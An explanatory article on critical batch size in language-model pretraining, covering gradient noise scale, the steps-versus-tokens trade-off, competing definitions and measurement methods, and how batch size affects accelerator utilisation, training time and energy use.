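# Critical batch size and large-batch training: effects on accelerator utilisation, training time and energy

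## Batches, training steps, accelerator utilisation and energy

Batch size is the amount of data a neural network processes between one update of its parameters and the next. For large language models it is usually millions of tokens, which developers spread over hundreds or thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A larger batch lets more chips work at once and reduces the number of sequential updates, so engineers who want a shorter training run tend to increase the batch size. Beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, however, a run needs markedly more data, and so more computation, to reach the same quality. This threshold rises during training, so some developers start with a small batch and enlarge it along the way. A shorter run does not necessarily use less electricity.

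### Training a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that builds open models, reports that four widely used tokenisers produce between 1.4 and 1.6 tokens per English word on Wikipedia articles. The model uses its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The loss measures error and is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training moves all the parameters a little way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

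Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every update would be hopelessly slow. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a random sample instead, and that sample is the batch. In the form that Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, write out, leaving aside optional penalty terms, the rule is:

new parameters = old parameters − η × g

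Here g is the average gradient over the examples in the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Averaging matters because a single example gives a very noisy estimate of the true gradient. If the examples are independent, the variance of g is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*). Doubling the batch halves the variance and doubles the arithmetic. This is worthwhile when the batch is tiny, because most of each update is noise, but when the batch is huge, g is already close to the true gradient and the extra arithmetic hardly improves it.

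Few language models are trained with the plain rule. Adam, the usual replacement, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that consistently large gradients do not produce outsized steps. AdamW, a variant, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each update (weight decay). In Hugging Face's survey of recent models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 were trained with a newer optimiser, Muon, and the rest with AdamW.

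The learning rate follows a schedule during the run. Nearly all schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate rises from zero to its peak. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that warmup guards against the instability that large gradients cause in a freshly initialised model. After warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, commonly to a tenth of the peak, and a linear schedule lowers it in a straight line. Warmup-stable-decay holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only over the last 10–20% of tokens, so the developer doesn't have to decide the length of the run in advance.

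Researchers disagree about which learning-rate schedule is best. Hugging Face found that warmup-stable-decay caught up with cosine by the end of training. But in *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of 111 million to 1.7 billion parameters and got the lowest loss by decaying the learning rate linearly to zero, given a well-chosen peak rate and about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio usually taken as compute-optimal. Their explanation is that a falling learning rate averages gradient noise over many successive updates. A larger batch averages it within one update, so the two partly substitute for each other, and a comparison of batch sizes is reliable only if it also handles the learning rate well.

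### Splitting a batch across chips

Each update has three parts: a forward pass that computes the loss, a backward pass that computes the gradients, and an optimiser step that changes the parameters. The chip stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, and the memory they take up grows in proportion to the amount of data it handles at one time. A single GPU can therefore hold only a small piece of a modern batch, called a microbatch.

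There are two ways to build a full batch out of microbatches. In gradient accumulation, a chip processes several of them one after another, adds up the gradients and updates the parameters only after the last. In data parallelism, several copies of the model (replicas) process different microbatches at the same moment and then average their gradients over the network. Most large runs combine the two:

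batch = microbatch × accumulation passes × replicas

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on GPU clusters, gives an example with a target batch of about 4 million tokens, or 1,024 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each. Each GPU can fit two sequences at a time. With 128 GPUs, each GPU must make four passes before every update (2 × 4 × 128 = 1,024), while with 512 GPUs each needs only one, so every update takes less time.

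Apart from rounding, the update is identical in both cases, so a research laboratory with few chips can imitate a very large batch by accumulating gradients. Accumulation adds memory traffic and time, and *Batch Size*, in the documentation of the MaxText training library, warns that it can use the chip less efficiently than one large microbatch would. In the example, each GPU has only one sequence at 1,024 replicas, so data parallelism over whole sequences cannot use any more chips. To use more, the engineers must either split the model or the sequences across devices or enlarge the batch.

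### Steps and training time

Two identities connect batch size to the length of a run. If D is the token budget, the total number of tokens processed, then the number of updates, or steps, is

S = D / B

and

training time = S × time per step.

According to Hugging Face, Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which takes 350,000 steps. DeepSeek's run processed ten times as many tokens in batches of about 60 million, which takes roughly 230,000 steps. The actual number was somewhat higher because the run began with a smaller batch. With Llama's batch size, DeepSeek's run would have needed 3.5 million steps.

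Shallue and colleagues use the second identity, that training time equals the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the hardware. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss does not depend on the hardware, but the time per step does. Suppose doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. If the number of chips also doubles, and communication between them adds no time, each step takes as long as before and the run finishes in half the time. If the number of chips stays the same and they were already fully utilised, each step takes twice as long and the total training time is unchanged.

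Much of the research on critical batch size measures only the number of optimisation steps. For instance, in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) simulate large batches by gradient accumulation and count steps rather than hours. This is a sensible way to study the algorithm, but showing that fewer steps save time requires measuring how long the steps take on real hardware.

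### Utilisation, power and energy

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPs is the number of operations, and FLOP/s is the number per second. The literature often confuses the two, so *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) begins by defining them. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives this figure from two operations in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about twice as many in the backward pass. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOPs, plus a usually small amount for attention.

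Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak rate that this necessary arithmetic takes up:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOPs per token / peak FLOP/s

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) excludes work that the model does not strictly require, such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory. In practice, MFU is well below 100%. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA treat 35–50% as healthy and found an average of about 20% across a group of the company's clusters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, or 18% once the slow minutes after restarts are included. Reported figures can also be unreliable. For one 288-GPU job at NVIDIA, the software overcounted the model's arithmetic and reported an MFU of 54%, while hardware counters indicated 26%.

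Monitoring tools display a different quantity as "GPU utilisation", which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, a program on the GPU, was executing. This percentage does not depend on how much of the chip the kernel used. Engineers at Facebook pointed out in a 2019 talk that a single thread running continuously gives a reading of 100% while occupying perhaps 0.1% of the chip's resources. The percentage also includes time a kernel spends waiting for data from memory or another chip.

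The utilisation counter and MFU can differ widely. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) reports almost 3,000 short training runs on single GPUs of six types. On an AMD chip, the counter read 100% at every batch size, while MFU rose from 1.2% with one sequence to 44% with 128. With only one sequence, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory rather than calculating. A larger microbatch uses each fetched parameter in more calculations.

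Power, in watts, is the rate at which a chip draws electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), an account of training a small model on one GPU, reports about 350 watts at about 49,000 tokens per second, or 2.0 watt-hours per million tokens, not counting the host computer or cooling. Power varies much less than useful work does. On an NVIDIA A100, Enskat and Wiesner measured 189 watts at an MFU of 0.4% and 307 watts at 28%. The chip did seventy times as much arithmetic per second for 1.6 times the power, so the energy per token fell roughly fortyfold. This comparison is extreme, because training with one short sequence per chip is very inefficient, but it shows how much energy an underused accelerator wastes.

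### Three possible savings

Put together, these definitions give time and energy for a whole run. Let n be the number of chips, F the peak rate of each and P its average power:

training time = 6ND / (n × F × MFU)

chip energy = n × P × training time = 6ND × P / (F × MFU)

Batch size appears in neither formula and acts only through the quantities that do. A larger batch reduces the number of sequential steps, which lets more chips share the same run and so raises n. It also raises MFU by spreading the time taken by the optimiser step and gradient exchange, which happen once per update, over more tokens. If the microbatch grows, a larger batch can raise MFU further by filling each chip better. Extra accumulation passes spread the fixed time over more tokens but don't fill the chip any better.

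The number of chips cancels out of the energy formula. An example is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the earlier 4-million-token batch, using H100s with an assumed MFU of 40% and an assumed draw of 658 watts each.

| | 128 GPUs | 512 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation passes per step | 4 | 1 |
| Steps | 334,000 | 334,000 |
| Time per step | 3.5 s | 0.87 s |
| Training time | 13.4 days | 3.4 days |
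| GPU-hours | 41,300 | 41,300 |
| GPU energy | 27 MWh | 27 MWh |

The larger cluster finishes ten days earlier but saves no electricity. Scaling to 2,048 GPUs, still with two sequences on each, would require a batch four times as large and would again shorten training without saving energy.

Even that is optimistic, because MFU usually falls as clusters grow. The 658-watt figure comes from *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, in which Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two 4,096-token sequences per H100. As they went from 128 GPUs to 2,048, the batch grew from about 1 million tokens to 17 million. Throughput per GPU fell by 37% because the GPUs spent more time waiting for one another, but power per GPU fell by only 6%, to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy. MFU also fell when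 they kept the batch at 131,000 tokens, dropping from 40% on 16 GPUs to below 15% on 256, because each GPU had too little work.

The remaining quantity in the formulas, D, is the number of tokens the run needs to reach its target loss. D stays nearly constant up to the critical batch size, then rises, and time and energy rise with it unless something else improves. Zhang and colleagues place the threshold where a run needs 20% more tokens than perfect scaling would require. At that point, energy per token must be 17% lower than with a smaller batch for the run to break even on energy. A developer whose chips were already well used with a smaller batch is unlikely to achieve that reduction, but one whose chips were mostly idle may achieve it easily. Whether large batches save energy therefore depends on how both the number of tokens needed and the energy used per token change with batch size,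 and both must be measured for the same model on the same machines.

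## The trade-off between fewer steps and more tokens

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but each further increase improves it less. McCandlish and colleagues calculated the effect on a single update, then summed it over a whole run to get a simple curve relating the number of steps to the number of tokens. The most common definition of the critical batch size comes from this curve.

### The gain from one step

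Let G be the true gradient, averaged over all the data the model could train on, and let g be the gradient of one batch. On average g equals G, but any particular batch adds noise with covariance Σ/B. The matrix Σ describes single examples: how much each component of the gradient varies from one example to the next, and which components vary together. After a small update, the loss is approximately

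L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η Gᵀg + ½η² gᵀHg

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss surface curves. The term in η is the progress from moving downhill. The term in η² corrects for the slope changing along the way. Averaging over all possible batches gives

expected loss = L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

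where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise vanishes from the downhill term because it helps as often as it hurts. It stays in the curvature term, since a random sideways step from the floor of a valley leads uphill in either direction. This penalty is the only part of the expression that depends on batch size.

A higher learning rate increases both the progress and the penalty. The rate that strikes the best balance, and the reduction in loss it achieves, are

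best learning rate = ηmax / (1 + Bnoise/B)

gain per step = maximum gain / (1 + Bnoise/B)

with

Bnoise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

The maximum gain per step is what a noiseless gradient would achieve. A batch equal to the full noise scale, Bnoise, gets half of that maximum, while a batch a tenth as large gets 9% and one ten times as large gets 91%. Increasing the batch from a tenth of Bnoise to Bnoise therefore makes each step 5.5 times as productive, but the next tenfold increase multiplies productivity by only 1.8.

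The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it in full. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel, leaving

Bsimple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Researchers usually measure the gradient noise scale as Bsimple, which is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all components, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, |G|². For a batch of B examples, the expected squared error of the batch gradient is Bsimple/B times |G|². When B = Bsimple, the error is typically as large as the true gradient.

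McCandlish and colleagues call the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but report that the two noise scales usually differ only by a small constant factor. They compared both with the measured critical batch size on one task, recognising house numbers in photographs, where the full noise scale was the better predictor.

### The curve for a whole run

If a batch of size B achieves only 1/(1 + Bnoise/B) of the maximum gain, then matching one noiseless step takes 1 + Bnoise/B steps. Those steps process B + Bnoise tokens. Suppose a run with noiseless gradients would reach the target loss in Smin steps. Adding up the cost of matching each of them gives

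S = Smin + Dmin / B

D = Dmin + B × Smin

Dmin is the sum of the noise scale over all the noiseless steps. It is also the number of tokens that a run with a tiny batch would need, just as Smin is the number of steps that a run with an enormous batch would need. Neither limit is reachable in practice. Eliminating B gives the curve:

(S/Smin − 1) × (D/Dmin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is the ratio of the two minimums, Bcrit = Dmin/Smin, which allows a more convenient form:

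D = Dmin (1 + B/Bcrit)

S = Smin (1 + Bcrit/B)

Bcrit is therefore the average noise scale over the run. The noise scale can change a great deal during training without altering the shape of the curve, if the batch size stays fixed. But the average depends on where the run stops. Reaching a lower target loss requires training for longer, and gradients late in training are noisier relative to their size, which raises Bcrit.

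As an example, take a target loss with Dmin = 100 billion tokens and Bcrit = 4 million tokens, which makes Smin 25,000 steps.

| Batch size (tokens) | Tokens needed | Steps needed | Tokens spent per further step saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 125 billion | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| 4 million | 200 billion | 50,000 | 4 million |
| 16 million | 500 billion | 31,250 | 64 million |
| 64 million | 1,700 billion | 26,563 | 1,024 million |

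Raising the batch size from 1 million to 4 million tokens removes 60% of the steps and adds 60% to the total tokens. Going from 4 million to 16 million removes only 37.5% of the remaining steps and multiplies the total tokens by 2.5. The last column shows the extra tokens needed per step saved, which McCandlish and colleagues derive as B²/Bcrit. Because this grows with the square of the batch size, saving a step takes few extra tokens well below the critical batch size but soon takes prohibitively many above it.

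If the number of chips grows with the batch, training time at best falls in proportion to the steps column, while computation rises in proportion to the tokens column. A run at the critical batch size needs twice Dmin, so it matches the energy use of a run with a very small batch only if it uses half as much energy per token.

### Do real runs follow the curve?

The derivation rests on what the paper calls "many unfounded assumptions". It approximates the loss only to second order, assumes plain stochastic gradient descent with the best possible learning rate at every step, and treats the step that lowers the loss most immediately as the best step for the whole run. The last assumption is wrong, because always taking that step makes the parameters bounce from side to side across the steep directions and make little progress along the shallow ones. The same work reports that, in two quite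 different models, ordinary training settled into updates about twice as large as the best single step.

The formula can correctly predict the relative speed of different batch sizes even if it mispredicts the progress of each step. McCandlish and colleagues tested its predictions of relative speed. For each task, they tried many batch sizes, searched for the best constant learning rate at each, and recorded the steps and examples needed to reach a series of targets. The curve fitted most of the results well across image recognition, games and a small language model. The critical batch size ranged from tens of images for a simple image model to about 100,000 tokens for the language model and millions of frames for the video game Dota 2.

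The noise scale was a rougher guide. It overestimated the critical batch size about eightfold for house numbers and underestimated it tenfold for one-against-one Dota. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) object that the link between the two depends on plain gradient descent and equal curvature, neither of which holds for language models trained with Adam. Without those assumptions, a developer doesn't know whether a reliable factor exists for converting a noise scale into a batch size, or what it would be. For the open OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the noise scale was orders of magnitude below the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured directly. This counts against using the noise scale to predict the critical batch size, but not against the curve, which researchers can fit to training runs without measuring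 gradient noise.

Shallue and colleagues found independent evidence for this shape at almost the same time. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, and counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on data outside the training set. In every combination, doubling a small batch halved the number of steps, but further doublings helped less and less until they made no difference. The equation S = Smin + Dmin/B has the same three regions: Dmin/B dominates when B is small, both terms matter at intermediate sizes, and S is close to Smin when B is very large.

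The batch size at which perfect scaling ended varied enormously. On the same photographs, the image model ResNet-50 could use much larger batches than the older VGG-11. On the same text, a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could use larger batches than a recurrent network. Momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent gradients, also extended perfect scaling to larger batches, although it brought no benefit at small batch sizes. The critical batch size therefore depends on the model, the data and the optimiser, so a figure from one training recipe may not suit another.

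Golmant, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) described the same three phases in *On the Computational Inefficiency of Large Batch Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the number of steps fell in proportion as the batch grew to about 2,048 images, then levelled off. A language model and an image-segmentation model failed to match their small-batch results beyond batches of about 32 and 64 examples respectively. In these experiments, the gains ended before the batch filled the available GPU memory, so using all the hardware wasted computation.

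The difference is partly due to method. Golmant and colleagues chose a learning rate that worked for a small batch and either kept it or scaled it up by a fixed rule, whereas Shallue and colleagues ran a new search at every batch size, usually with 100 trials. Shallue and colleagues suggest that poor learning rates at large batch sizes may explain the Golmant group's less consistent results. The Golmant experiments also gave every batch size the same number of passes through the data. According to the curve, a large batch needs more data to reach the same loss, so with equal passes it will end at a higher loss.

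The same reasoning helps to settle an older dispute about whether large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues found that larger batches gave better results when the number of steps was fixed, because they processed more data, while smaller batches did better when the amount of data was fixed, because they took more steps. They found no evidence that large batches necessarily harm quality, though they sometimes needed changes to the training method. For example, ResNet-50 could not reach its target within the training budget with batches above 16,384 images until they added label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions.

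All this work used models that are small by present standards, but the curve has since held up reasonably well on larger language models. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They describe the fit as decent across model sizes and target losses, except at very small batch sizes.

### Three definitions of "critical"

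The curve bends gradually, so the critical batch size depends on how much waste a researcher will accept. Researchers use at least three definitions of it.

The definition above, Bcrit = Dmin/Smin, gives the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens (Dmin) and twice the minimum number of steps (Smin). It gives time and computation equal weight, but doubling the computation is expensive for a large training run.

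Zhang and colleagues count their 20% allowance from the optimal batch size, Bopt, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and token budget. When they fit the steps with the equation S = a + b/B, which is the same curve with a = Smin and b = Dmin, their threshold becomes

critical batch size (20%) = b/(5a) + 1.2 Bopt = Bcrit/5 + 1.2 Bopt

Bergsma and colleagues convert between the two definitions by multiplying the 20% threshold by five. This is accurate if Bopt is tiny, but Bopt was 131,072 tokens in the fits by Zhang and colleagues, which adds about 157,000 tokens to the threshold. Multiplying by five therefore overstates Bcrit by almost a fifth for a threshold of 1 million tokens. It overstates Bcrit by a factor of 2.5 for a threshold of 262,000 tokens, which is at the lower end of what Zhang and colleagues suggest for models below a billion parameters.

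To find the largest batch size that does not noticeably raise the loss, Merrill and colleagues continue training from a saved checkpoint with several batch sizes. They choose the largest one whose loss after 2 billion more tokens is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size. They admit that the 0.01 tolerance is arbitrary. It also becomes more lenient as training proceeds, because the loss falls more slowly and a gap of 0.01 comes to represent many more tokens of training.

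In the worked example, the first definition puts the threshold at 4 million tokens. Limiting the total tokens to 20% above Dmin puts it at 800,000. At that batch size, the run needs 120 billion tokens instead of 200 billion but takes 150,000 steps instead of 50,000. Two engineers could therefore both say they train "at the critical batch size" even though one run takes three times as long as the other.

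Published results allow the same comparison for a real model. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on about 12 billion tokens at eight batch sizes, tuning the weight decay for each. The table applies the definitions to those runs, using their fit for Bcrit and applying the 0.01 tolerance to the final loss, not to a short continuation from a checkpoint.

| Threshold | Batch size (tokens) |
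|---|---|
| Lowest loss (optimal batch size) | 0.5 million |
| 20% more tokens than Dmin | 0.9 million |
| Largest tested batch within 0.01 of the lowest loss | 1.0 million |
| 20% more tokens than perfect scaling from the optimal batch size | 1.5 million |
| Twice Dmin | 4.4 million |

The highest threshold is almost nine times the optimal batch size and about five times the lowest of the other figures. With a fixed token budget, the loss was 2.637 at a batch size of 4.1 million tokens, just below Bcrit, and 2.563 at the optimal batch size. That gap is more than seven times the tolerance that Merrill and colleagues allow. A developer who adopts Bcrit without training on the extra tokens will get a noticeably worse model.

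### Very small batches

In real runs, the optimal batch size is well above the smallest possible one, although the equation D = Dmin (1 + B/Bcrit) implies that shrinking the batch always saves tokens. In the same 610-million-parameter experiment, the loss rose from 2.563 at about 516,000 tokens per batch to 2.579 at about 129,000. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that, as long as more data always lowers the loss, the fixed batch size with the lowest loss for a given number of tokens also needs the fewest tokens to reach that loss.

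Poor tuning explains at least part of the failure. At the smallest batch size, the default settings gave a loss of 2.595, so adjusting the weight decay alone closed half the gap to the optimum. Bergsma and colleagues suspect that other settings, such as how quickly Adam's running averages discount old gradients, cause the rest. McCandlish and colleagues had seen a similar departure from the curve on some Atari games and offered a similar guess.

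The curve's failure at small batch sizes hardly matters for large training runs, since nobody would choose a batch so small that it leaves most of the chips idle. But it does affect the measurement of Dmin, the "minimum" number of tokens. Dmin is extrapolated to batch sizes where the curve no longer holds, so it may be lower than any real run can achieve.

### A constant learning rate

The failure that Zhou and colleagues report is more serious, because it occurs at batch sizes developers use. They trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, and studied the stable phase of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, when the learning rate is constant. Early on, smaller batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens, as the curve implies. Later the loss curves crossed, and larger batches needed fewer tokens. No choice of Dmin and Smin can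 reproduce this crossing, because in the original equation D always rises with B.

Their explanation goes back to the expected loss after one step. McCandlish and colleagues let the learning rate fall as the batch shrinks, which keeps the noise penalty under control, so even a tiny batch makes some progress. If η is the same for every batch size, nothing limits the penalty. With the curvature set to 1 in every direction, the expected gain becomes

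gain per step = η|G|² − ½η² (|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

and, for a small learning rate, matching one noiseless step takes about

1 / (1 − ½η Bnoise/B) steps.

This number goes to infinity as B falls towards ½ηBnoise. At that batch size, the noise cancels all the progress and the loss stops falling. The noise scale rises during training, and this minimum batch size rises with it, so a batch that worked well early on can later become too small.

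The tokens needed also rise without limit as the batch size approaches the floor, because training takes too many steps, and as it grows very large, because each step processes too much data. An optimum must lie in between. If the noise scale were constant, the formula would put it at ηBnoise, twice the floor.

In a real run the noise scale changes, and Zhou and colleagues found no simple formula for the whole range. They therefore join three pieces into one smooth curve:

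- With few steps (very large batches), D = c₁/(S − Smin) + c₂.
- Around the optimum, D = c₃(S − Sopt)² + Dmin.
- With many steps (small batches), D = c₄S + c₅.

Here Dmin is the lowest point of the curve, which a real run can reach, and no longer the limit as the batch size approaches zero. Sopt is the number of steps at that point. Two batch sizes replace Bcrit. Bopt = Dmin/Sopt is the optimal batch size, and Bmin = c₄ is the smallest that can reach the target loss. Both increase as the target loss falls, which the researchers use to justify enlarging the batch during training.

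The crossing was observed directly, but the new formula has weaker support. It has ten parameters, and requiring the pieces to join smoothly leaves six free, compared with two in the original curve. Each batch size contributes only one data point per target loss, and four of the five models had only eight batch sizes, so a close fit is weak evidence for the formula. The points also come from smoothed loss curves, not the raw losses.

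The experiments also do not show that the warmup-stable-decay schedule causes the new curve. McCandlish and colleagues used constant learning rates in most of their tests, and Zhang and colleagues trained language models at a constant rate while averaging the parameters over recent steps. Both obtained the original curve. The results probably differ because these two groups adjusted the learning rate to the batch size, whereas Zhou and colleagues used a rate of 0.0006 for every batch size and model. If so, the original curve describes what well-tuned runs can achieve, while the new one describes the effect of changing the batch size without adjusting the learning rate.

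The final learning-rate decay could also change the ranking of batch sizes. Lowering the learning rate suppresses gradient noise, which should help small batches most because their gradients are the noisiest. Zhou and colleagues continued one comparison through the decay phase, but it was between a growing batch and a fixed one. They did not test whether two fixed batch sizes would stay in the same order after the decay.

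## How the critical batch size is measured and how it grows during a run

The critical batch size grows during training, so a model can use much larger batches efficiently late in a run than early on. Any single figure for a whole run is therefore an average. In experiments by McCandlish and colleagues, the critical batch size typically rose tenfold or more during a run. For their small language model, it was about 700 tokens early in training and averaged 100,000 over the run. For an ImageNet classifier, it was 1,000 images early in training and averaged 15,000.

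### Why it grows

The gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is the variance of the gradient across single examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. As the loss approaches a minimum, the average gradient shrinks while the variance stays roughly constant. If the average gradient halves in length, the noise scale quadruples, and the batch must be four times as large to estimate the gradient's direction as accurately.

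Early in training, a language model can learn the same basic patterns, such as which words are common, from almost any text, so the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Once the model has learned these, many rarer patterns remain, and the gradients of most examples point in unrelated directions.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. Part of a language model's loss is the entropy of text, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face. The rest, the reducible loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next token and the model's predictions. It equals the average evidence that one token provides against the model, so a model with half the reducible loss takes twice as many tokens to tell apart from a perfect one. A useful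 gradient must at least detect that the model is wrong. They therefore conjecture that

noise scale ∝ 1 / (loss − entropy of text)

This argument predicts how fast the critical batch size grows, but not how large it is. With a reducible loss of 0.5, six tokens are typically enough to give odds of 20 to 1 against the model, yet critical batch sizes run to millions of tokens. Working out how to change billions of parameters takes far more data than detecting an error, and the argument doesn't show that this extra requirement stays constant during training.

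An older formula comes from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models, which relate the critical batch size to the total loss L:

Bcrit ≈ 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens

This gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4, 1.1 million at a loss of 3 and 7.4 million at a loss of 2. It doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. OpenAI's researchers expected the noise scale to become infinite as the loss approached the entropy of text. They didn't know that entropy and saw no sign that their models were near it, so they chose a formula that becomes infinite at zero loss.

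The two formulas are hard to tell apart until a model's loss gets close to the entropy of text. If that entropy is 1.7, a fall in loss from 2.5 to 2.1 halves the reducible loss, so the information-theoretic rule doubles the noise scale, while OpenAI's formula multiplies the critical batch size by 2.3. When the loss falls again from 2.1 to 1.9, the information-theoretic rule gives another doubling, while OpenAI's formula gives a factor of 1.6.

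OpenAI's researchers also found that the threshold depended on the loss and not directly on model size. Bergsma and colleagues later disputed this. In their runs, a power law in the loss held only among models of the same size or with the same number of tokens per parameter, and the amount of training data predicted the threshold better. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open dataset of noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs, supports the older view. Language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters had roughly the same noise scale whenever they had the same loss. Larger models reach a given loss with less data, so loss alone and data alone cannot both determine the threshold.

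### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

Finding the critical batch size by training many models to the same loss is expensive, whereas one ordinary run is enough to estimate the noise scale. The method relies on the fact that noise makes a gradient longer. On average, the squared length of the gradient from a batch of size B is

|g|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns, and their solution is

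|G|² ≈ (Bbig |gbig|² − Bsmall |gsmall|²) / (Bbig − Bsmall)

tr(Σ) ≈ (|gsmall|² − |gbig|²) / (1/Bsmall − 1/Bbig)

If a batch of 1 million tokens is split evenly across eight GPUs, each GPU processes 125,000 tokens. If the squared length of the gradient averages 9 on single GPUs and 2 for the combined gradient, then |G|² is (2,000,000 − 1,125,000)/875,000 = 1, tr(Σ) is 1 million, and the noise scale is 1 million tokens.

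Data-parallel training already produces both gradients, since each replica computes its own before the replicas average them. The measurement adds almost no overhead, but a single step gives a very unreliable result because the estimate of |G|² is a small difference between two large numbers. It can even be negative, as it was for some of the batches that Merrill and colleagues sampled. Researchers average |G|² and tr(Σ) separately over many steps before dividing, because averaging the ratios would bias the estimate upwards.

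Gradient lengths for individual examples give a more precise estimate, but training software normally sums the examples' gradients without calculating each one's length. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) devised a way to compute these lengths during the backward pass. They also found that the noise scale of the normalisation layers, small parts of a transformer that rescale its intermediate results, predicts the noise scale of the whole model well. Measuring only those layers did not slow training.

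The noise scale depends on the learning rate, so even a precise estimate can mislead. McCandlish and colleagues describe this dependence using the temperature of training, which for plain gradient descent with small batches is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size. Partway through two runs, one on images and one on text, they cut the temperature by a factor of 16. The noise scale rose about 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the original settings. At a high temperature, the parameters bounce around on the steep walls of a valley in the loss surface. Lowering the temperature lets them settle near the floor, where |G| is small and the noise scale is therefore large.

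The noise scale is not very informative unless the learning rate is well tuned. In one comparison by Aach and colleagues, multiplying the learning rate by 8 or 16 changed a language model's noise scale by almost a factor of ten. With a well-chosen learning rate for each batch size, the noise scale followed nearly the same path across a 16-fold range of batch sizes.

Some of the growth that researchers see during a run may come from the learning-rate schedule rather than the falling loss. In McCandlish and colleagues' ImageNet runs, the noise scale was between 2,000 and 100,000 images in the main phase of training and reached hundreds of thousands, even millions, after the learning rate dropped.

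These estimates all use the simple noise scale, which leaves out differences in curvature. McCandlish and colleagues used line searches to account for curvature without computing the Hessian. They took a gradient from a batch of a given size, moved the parameters various distances along it, and recorded the largest reduction in loss. Repeating this for many batch sizes shows directly where the gain per step levels off. For a classifier of house numbers, small batches gave nearly the full gain early in training, but later only larger batches did.

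### Branched training

Merrill and colleagues use branched training, which continues from a checkpoint at several batch sizes instead of relying on gradient noise. Each copy of the model trains with the original batch size multiplied by a different factor k, and with the learning rate multiplied by √k for Adam or by k for plain gradient descent. After 2 billion tokens, the largest k for which the smoothed loss is within the 0.01 tolerance gives the critical batch size.

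Branched training starts from a checkpoint, so it measures the critical batch size at one point in the run, whereas training many models from scratch gives a single figure for the whole run. Branched training also needs much less compute. Testing eight batch sizes takes 16 billion tokens per checkpoint, or 128 billion in total for the eight late checkpoints tested from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

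In both the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the critical batch size started near zero, grew quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The researchers judged that the smaller model's critical batch size had reached 2,048 documents by 168 billion tokens of training and 4,096 documents by 503 billion.

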